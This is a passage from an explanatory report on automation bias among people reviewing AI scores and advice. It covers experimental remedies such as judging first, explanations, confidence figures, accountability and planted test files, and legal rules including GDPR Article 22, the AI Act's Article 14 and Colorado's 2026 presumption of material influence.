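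Differences between the tasks may explain why forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds. Someone who has noticed a pile of rice on the plate can easily see that the AI has overlooked it. A physician who is unsure what she heard has less reason to keep her first answer. Forcing also makes people think about one case at a time, but they need to compare many cases to notice that a system has broken down.

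#### Whose errors judging first prevents

Neither experiment tested what happens when people start with a prejudice. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of innocent claimants in group A and 5% in group B, while a caseworker reading the files without it wrongly suspects 30% in group A and 10% in group B. If judging each case before seeing the model's output makes her always keep her own opinion, the model's errors no longer affect her decisions, but group A's rate of wrongful decisions is three times group B's, rather than twice as it would be if she followed the model.

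A more realistic caseworker would sometimes change her mind, and it matters which advice changes it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite research by Lu and Yin suggesting that people who are confident in their own judgment but understand little about AI may rely too much on models that reinforce their biases and too little on models that could correct them. Making their own judgment before seeing the model's advice could strengthen this tendency, because it gives them a clear opinion to compare with the advice.

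### Hiding the score until the evidence is on record

A caseworker could instead list the facts in the file that suggest fraud and those that suggest honesty, without reaching a verdict, before she sees the score. The score could not then influence what she looks for, and she would have no verdict to defend. Listing facts on both sides might also reduce confirmation bias, although she could still search harder for one kind than the other.

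This procedure may have another advantage over recording a verdict, because if the office also shows her what went into the score, she can cross those facts off her list and avoid counting them twice.

In the closest trial, Everett and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 American physicians work through written cases with an AI, and compared the results when the AI or the physician gave an opinion first. The physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bihorac points to an additional analysis of 58 exchanges. When the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%.

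An office that uses a chatbot therefore needs to hide the caseworker's opinion from the chatbot as well as the chatbot's opinion from her. Otherwise she may form a suspicion independently, type it in, and mistake the chatbot's repetition of it for a second opinion. Bihorac recommends that the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. A fraud score calculated before anyone opens the file is not influenced by the caseworker's opinion, unless her earlier decisions helped to train the model.

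Delaying advice until people have solved a case themselves may also lose the time the advice would have saved, according to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experiment on explanations. Caseworkers with forty files would then have a reason to type something brief and meaningless to make the score appear.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations are meant to help people see when a system has reasoned badly, but they can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on more than 1,500 online participants, who either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test.

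On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw which words had led to the answer reached 88%. Explanations helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions, but not on the book reviews.

Vered, Livni and colleagues found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations did not reduce automation bias in a game and a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. The explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, so an employer might still want them. In a 2023 study that Bihorac describes, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy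 by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

#### Why explanations worked in large mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this by having people solve mazes with four possible exits, with advice from an AI that named the correct exit 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

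The highlighted route had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people used it.

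A maze is unusual because a correctly drawn route shows whether the answer is right, whereas most explanations of a fraud score do not show whether the score is right. If the system lists a claimant's postcode and household size as the reasons for a high score, a caseworker can confirm both and still not know whether the claimant cheated. If it reports that the claimant's declared income is €300 below the employer's figure and shows the relevant line in both documents, the caseworker can check the discrepancy in a minute. This difference may also help explain why one-sentence explanations barely affected the Dutch police officers' trust.

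#### The study of car prices

A 2026 study suggests that transparency can increase negative consultations, in which people change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was wrong half the time, and about half of the participants saw which features of the car had influenced its answer.

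People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. Among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to a similar degree, those who found it more transparent had fewer negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also make the AI look competent and accountable, and that the second effect was larger.

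However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured the feeling of transparency after the task, and people who had followed the AI may have called its reasoning clear because they had followed it. Directly comparing the groups with and without explanations is more reliable. The published correlations imply that the group with explanations had about 0.3 more negative consultations per person over the 12 cars, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 14% of the time. The study is therefore a reason not to assume that explanations help, but it does not establish that they did harm.

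Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and also concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They found more promise in getting people to verify advice, which is consistent with the maze experiments if the explanation makes verification practical.

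#### Explanations and prior beliefs

Explanations that contain only reasons for the system's answer could worsen confirmation bias. For example, if the system flags a claimant whom an official already suspects, the official sees only plausible reasons for that suspicion. Bansal and colleagues also gave people the best argument for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. People agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence advice, but their final decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

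Another proposal is that an AI could act as a devil's advocate and explain its doubts even when it agrees with the user. This would address false confirmation, which most remedies miss because they act only when the person and the machine disagree. The idea still needs a trial, and officials might soon learn to skip doubts that appear in every file.

### Showing how unsure the system is

If a system displays accurate confidence levels, reviewers can concentrate on the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. In each set of reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the half of its answers with the lowest confidence. Some participants said they accepted its advice only when its confidence was above a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%.

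But every group that received advice also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment does not show how much the confidence figure contributed. The meal experiment tested this by showing some people a message with the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. Even if the message made them doubt the AI's answer, it did not tell them the right one, and they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

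The confidence figure can be wrong. The AI that judged the reviews gave poor estimates of its own reliability until the researchers corrected them. Figures that are accurate on average can also mislead people about a minority. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to its assessments of 1,000 files, 750 from native-born claimants and 250 from foreign-born claimants. If it is right in 95% of the first group and 75% of the second, it is right in 90% overall. A caseworker who relies on the 90% figure for every file will check the foreign-born claimants' files too little.

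Showing users how uncertain a system is may not reduce confirmation bias either. Caseworkers can treat 70% confidence in fraud as weak evidence if they trust the claimant, or as more than enough if they distrust him. An office could prevent some of this by deciding in advance what level of confidence requires a second reviewer.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Accountability gives people a reason to check a system's advice, and explanations make that checking easier. In flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An office could apply this by asking staff to justify the quality of their decisions rather than how many files they clear or how rarely they override the system.

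Paying people for correct answers can also help. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly, and the higher bonus reduced over-reliance. In the experiment with carbon dioxide figures, a bonus had no consistent effect. Perhaps a reward helps mainly when people know how to find the right answer, as they do in a maze.

Accountability can increase over-reliance if managers question only overrides. It would be fairer for managers to wait until decisions have been made, then require reasons for a random sample of all of them, including those that agree with the system.

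Requiring staff to write down their reasons for someone else to read could reduce confirmation bias if they do not know what the reader wants to hear. If a caseworker who distrusts foreign-born claimants knows that her manager does too, she can satisfy him without looking for evidence in their favour. An outside reviewer who sees the file without the AI's score or the claimant's nationality would be harder to satisfy this way.

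### Training people on the system's mistakes

General courses about AI do not fully protect people from its errors. All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. One planted error suggested the nerve disease ALS for a woman with drooping eyelids whose blood test pointed to another illness. It also cited an electrical test of her muscles whose results the physicians had never received. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

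Letting people see the system fail seems more promising, since it gives them specific errors to look for. In the maze experiments, the AI made one or two mistakes during training, and participants learned immediately whether their answers were right. Many still over-relied on it afterwards when checking was difficult. The practice may have reduced over-reliance, but the experiments had no untrained group for comparison.

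People may also fail to learn from such errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Similarly, most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not report that the system had deteriorated, even when asked. Training may therefore have to tell people directly which answers were wrong and why.

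Training should also cover reviewers' errors. A caseworker who sees only cases the system wrongly flagged learns to distrust it, which may make her more confident in her prejudices. She also needs to see cases in which the system's score was right and a caseworker's suspicion or sympathy was wrong. From both, she could learn which kinds of cases the system and caseworkers each judge badly.

### Planting test cases

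Neely proposes that organisations plant known errors among the cases their staff review, measure how many the staff catch and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Because the right answers are known, managers can tell how often staff miss errors, which they cannot learn from agreement rates. Schlicker and colleagues also favour organisation-level controls, since an organisation can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer could see.

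Planting errors can measure over-reliance, but it has not been tested as a way to reduce it. It might help, because staff who expect a test have a reason to stay alert, and errors are easier to catch when they are less rare. But staff might learn to recognise the test files and check only those carefully. The test also needs files with correct scores, or a caseworker who rejects every recommendation would get full marks.

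Offices need more test files than they might expect. If one caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the whole office catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The results are therefore better for judging a procedure than for disciplining one person. The office should use invented or closed files for these tests.

Of these remedies, planted files are the most direct way to detect selective adherence. An office can give the same wrong high score to two invented files that differ only in the claimant's name, and send each to a different caseworker. If staff catch 60% of the false flags for Dutch names but only 50% for Moroccan names, they are treating identical evidence differently. With 200 files of each kind, this ten-point gap would only just be distinguishable from chance. Files planted with low scores would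 show whether staff also overrule the system more readily when it clears someone they distrust.

### Which remedies have been tested on real decisions about people

All the experiments in this section used simulations, prepared cases or puzzles, so none shows how these remedies affect real claimants or defendants. Agencies already use some of the remedies, but usually without a comparison group. Allegheny County's hotline workers judged each case before seeing the tool's score, and they often acted correctly when the score was wrong. But they also had evidence that the tool did not use, so judging first may not explain their success.

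The Colorado trial involved real decisions, but the researchers randomised only access to the score. The trial therefore cannot show whether the social workers' training on misleading scores or their team discussions made a difference.

An agency could test a remedy without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly assign some teams to record the evidence before seeing a score and let the others see the score immediately. It could then compare how many planted errors each set of teams catches and what later happens to the real families or claimants. It would have to report the results separately for the people its staff are most likely to distrust, because delaying the score could reduce errors overall while increasing them for those people.

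## What the law requires of human reviewers

Few laws require an agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors. Most require a person to take part in the decision, or set conditions for that person's work, on the assumption that the person will then genuinely review the decision. Evidence from experiments and real offices can help show whether reviewers behave this way.

### Article 22 and token reviews

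Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

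Because of the word "solely", a decision in which a person takes a real part falls outside the article, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018). Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture does not count.

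The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. It noted, among other things, that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers.

Authority, competence and access to the data are sensible conditions that an outsider can check, but they describe what a reviewer is able to do, not what the reviewer will do. Some participants in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues would have met all three conditions, yet they accepted the aid's diagnosis after opening every display that showed it was wrong.

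### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

A lender can also keep a person in the process but base the decision largely on another company's score. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the weights of the factors secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

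The EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the loan applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have made a decision, and the bank did not know how the score worked. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores.

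That agreement rate does not show how many refusals the score caused, since loan officers might have refused many of the same applicants based on the rest of the file. The judgment doesn't require anyone to find out how many. This is defensible, because an applicant has no way to test whether the score caused a refusal, and if a court wrongly finds that it did, the result is that a credit agency has to justify and explain its scores.

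The more serious weakness is that the ruling may not cover a lender that relies only moderately on a score, even though moderate influence can be enough to cause discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a biased system only loosely, but it still turned their preference for women into discrimination against women.

The judgment is also less helpful where one organisation both calculates and uses the score, such as a welfare office with its own fraud model. The scoring and the decision aren't split between two companies, so the dispute is again about whether the caseworker's review was more than a token one.

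### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts, even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 is unusual because it mentions automation bias by name.

The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The individual caseworker has no duty under either article.

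Little evidence suggests that awareness is enough. The Joint Research Centre warned professionals about a biased system, but they relied on it no less than others relied on a fair one. In the heart-sound trial, most physicians did not report that their AI had deteriorated, even when asked. The Act requires providers to make such malfunctions detectable, but making them detectable does not show that reviewers detect them.

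Article 14 does not mention confirmation bias. A caseworker who overrides high scores for native-born claimants and accepts them for foreign-born ones is using the power to override that the article protects. General bans on discrimination cover her conduct, but a provider could meet every requirement in Article 14 without helping anyone detect it.

#### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. However, where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes are the most likely to lead to someone being detained.

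Article 26 separately bars police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on such a search of recorded images. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in the GDPR. Under such a rule, Detroit police could have cited the line-up in Robert Williams's case as further evidence, although the contractor who picked him had only repeated the software's comparison.

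A second reviewer helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. If each confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both confirm the same false match only 9% of the time. But suppose one false match in five is such a close lookalike that everyone accepts it, and each reviewer independently accepts 12.5% of the others. Each still confirms 30% overall, but they now both confirm the same false match about 21% of the time. Separate verification stops one reviewer from copying the other, but the same lookalike can still fool both.

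#### When the duties start

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, and no court has had to decide what "remain aware" means.

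### The difficulty of proving automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that authorities will be able to enforce the awareness requirement. The requirement falls on the provider, but many causes of automation bias depend on where and how people use the system. A software company can put a warning on the screen but can do little about a caseworker's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself.

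Bias is especially difficult to prove in a single case. A claimant whose benefit stopped after a wrong score would have to show that the caseworker would have decided differently without it, but usually nobody recorded what the caseworker thought before seeing the score. There may also be explanations other than bias. The caseworker may have relied on the score sensibly, given what she knew of its past accuracy, or been too busy to read the file.

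Even good research on average error rates may not help an individual claimant. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimate that people make 126 errors after wrong advice for every 100 they would make without it. If the advice never prevents an error, it caused 26 of those 126, or about 21%. A court that asks whether the advice more probably than not caused the error would have to reject all 126 claims, including the 26 that are justified. The same figures would be strong evidence against the system as a whole, which suggests that regulators should look at many decisions together.

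Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. This would at least let a regulator ask whether a provider had used the best available design, without having to prove what a reviewer was thinking.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also emphasises working conditions in its guidance. Its 2025 *TechDispatch* on human oversight of automated decision-making warns against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safe. Reviewers need the information, time and power to intervene, and the organisation has to provide them. The guidance isn't binding law, but compliance with it would be easier to check than compliance with an awareness duty, because an inspector can count the files each reviewer has to handle.

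### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has dealt with the problem of proof by putting the burden on the organisation that uses the system. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Its duties start on 1 January 2027 and apply to a system that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

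The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that explain how to apply this test. If an employer reviews a system's score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the result (adopted text, quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters).

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies to her because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She could not rebut it if she had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

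| Evidence against the presumption | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She analysed other substantial information | She had grounds for a judgment of her own | Whether the score changed how she read that information |
| She had the time she needed | Workload did not force her to accept the score | Whether she used the time |
| She had the authority and expertise to decide | She was able to disagree | Whether she feared blame for disagreeing |
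| Her decision went against the score | She did not follow it in this case | Whether she follows it more readily for some groups |

These conditions match several known causes of over-reliance, and they are better targeted than a duty to be aware. But an employer could satisfy the first three and still misjudge the score's influence. The analysts in Anthropic's trial worked directly with the data and had the final say, yet the agent swayed most of their choices.

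In August, an earlier draft of the rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), set out two possible versions of the test. Under one, an employer could offer more direct evidence by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before the output was available to her. If that judgment matches her final decision, the output can't have changed her mind, though it may have stopped her from reconsidering. The other version relied on her review of other information, her authority and her knowledge of the subject, as the adopted rules largely do.

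#### What happens once the law applies

If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers its system, though this is not a violation. The employer must then tell people that it uses the system, explain the system's role within 30 days to anyone it turns down, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The statute defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also be able to learn which kinds of data went into the output and the main factors behind it, which would help her avoid counting the same evidence twice.

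According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The reviewer therefore gets no new AI advice, but she may still know the system's original output and her colleague's decision. The statute requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Explaining the system's role accurately may be difficult. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. The employer can easily give an accurate account if a formula combines the scores, but if a person weighs everything in her head, the account's accuracy depends on her memory of what influenced her. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent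 when they explained their choices.

#### What the law leaves out

The statute excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information. A chatbot that condenses an interview could fall outside it, provided it does not also score candidates or make recommendations. Yet a summary that omits a candidate's best answer can determine the hiring outcome, and the recruiter sees no score that might prompt doubt. The statute also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. Depending on how courts read that exclusion, the law might not cover a fraud score used by a caseworker, even though it covers decisions about public benefits.

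California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a wider gap. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that meets this test is exempt from all of the rules, so a review that adds little accuracy can remove the applicant's other protections. This gives employers the same incentive that the word "solely" creates in Europe.

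It is uncertain when Colorado's law will have any effect. Staney wrote in early December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, which sued in April over the law's predecessor. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation.

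Business groups think the rules go too far. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least a year between publication of the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw called too vague to plan around. Crenshaw also objected that the state had published no estimate of the costs, which is a fair complaint, though nobody has measured the benefits either. The presumption may lead employers to give reviewers more time, or to keep better records of the same quick reviews.

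### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that laws of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may override the advice, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems by offering a safeguard that does not work. Vendors and agencies can then blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

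Hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and in most experiments, people reject at least some wrong advice. But they seldom reject enough of it for an agency to rely on human review as a safeguard without testing it.

The second claim is about politics, so experiments on reviewers cannot settle it. In one example that fits the claim, Allegheny County officials responded to research on their tool's racial gap by saying that staff can always override the tool. This response had some merit, since staff often did. But an agency whose staff accept nearly every score could say the same, and an oversight rule that requires only the power to override would support that response.

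Green proposes shifting scrutiny to the period before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

The Colorado child protection trial shows that such evidence can be gathered, but even a large county had too few cases to determine how the score affected removals from home. A small town would struggle to gather even that much. It could rely on results from elsewhere, although the bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah show how differently judges can respond to the same tool.

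Green's rule would also be unfair, because it would require proof to justify using an algorithm but none to justify leaving decisions to officials alone, who may also be inaccurate and prejudiced. In Colorado, the large racial gap among lower-risk children appeared when teams had no score. A good solution would be to allow a limited, randomised trial to produce the evidence, and to stop using the system on a set date unless the results justify keeping it.

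Democratic approval is the weaker half of the proposal. In the Netherlands, political pressure to catch fraudsters helped cause the childcare benefits scandal, and a parliament under that pressure might well have approved the risk model. Requiring the tax office to show how many of its accusations were correct would have been more likely to stop it.

### Hearings, appeals and accountability

Human review can be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides correcting errors, people in automated systems can give reasons, treat the person affected with respect, slow a process down and take responsibility for the result. A woman who loses her housing benefit has an interest in someone hearing her, whether or not that person is good at spotting the system's wrong advice.

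A hearing can also correct errors that even a careful reading of the file would not reveal. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 claimants, and a caseworker who reads only their files clears ten. If 40 of the other 90 ask for a hearing and half of those bring documents that prove their case, the hearings clear another 20.

But 70 people in this example still lose their benefit, including 50 who never asked for a hearing. Those 50 may not have understood the letter or had time to appeal. A right to a hearing that people have to request tends to help those best able to request it, so it can't replace checks that the office carries out for everyone.

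A person contesting a decision also needs to know what to argue against. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, calls for reasons specific to the decision and a record of what the reviewer considered. Colorado's statute lets people correct factual errors, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A claimant can therefore have a mistaken income figure changed, but if the figure is right and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, her only remedy is the human review.

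The argument from accountability also has a limit. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure. Naming the caseworker as the decision-maker gives the claimant someone to complain about, but it is fair to the caseworker only if she had the time and information to decide otherwise. If she didn't, the managers who set her workload and bought the system should answer for the decision.

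These benefits justify giving people a hearing and an appeal. But Green's objection to using a reviewer as proof that a flawed system is safe still applies, because an office can give a claimant a respectful hearing about a score it should never have calculated.
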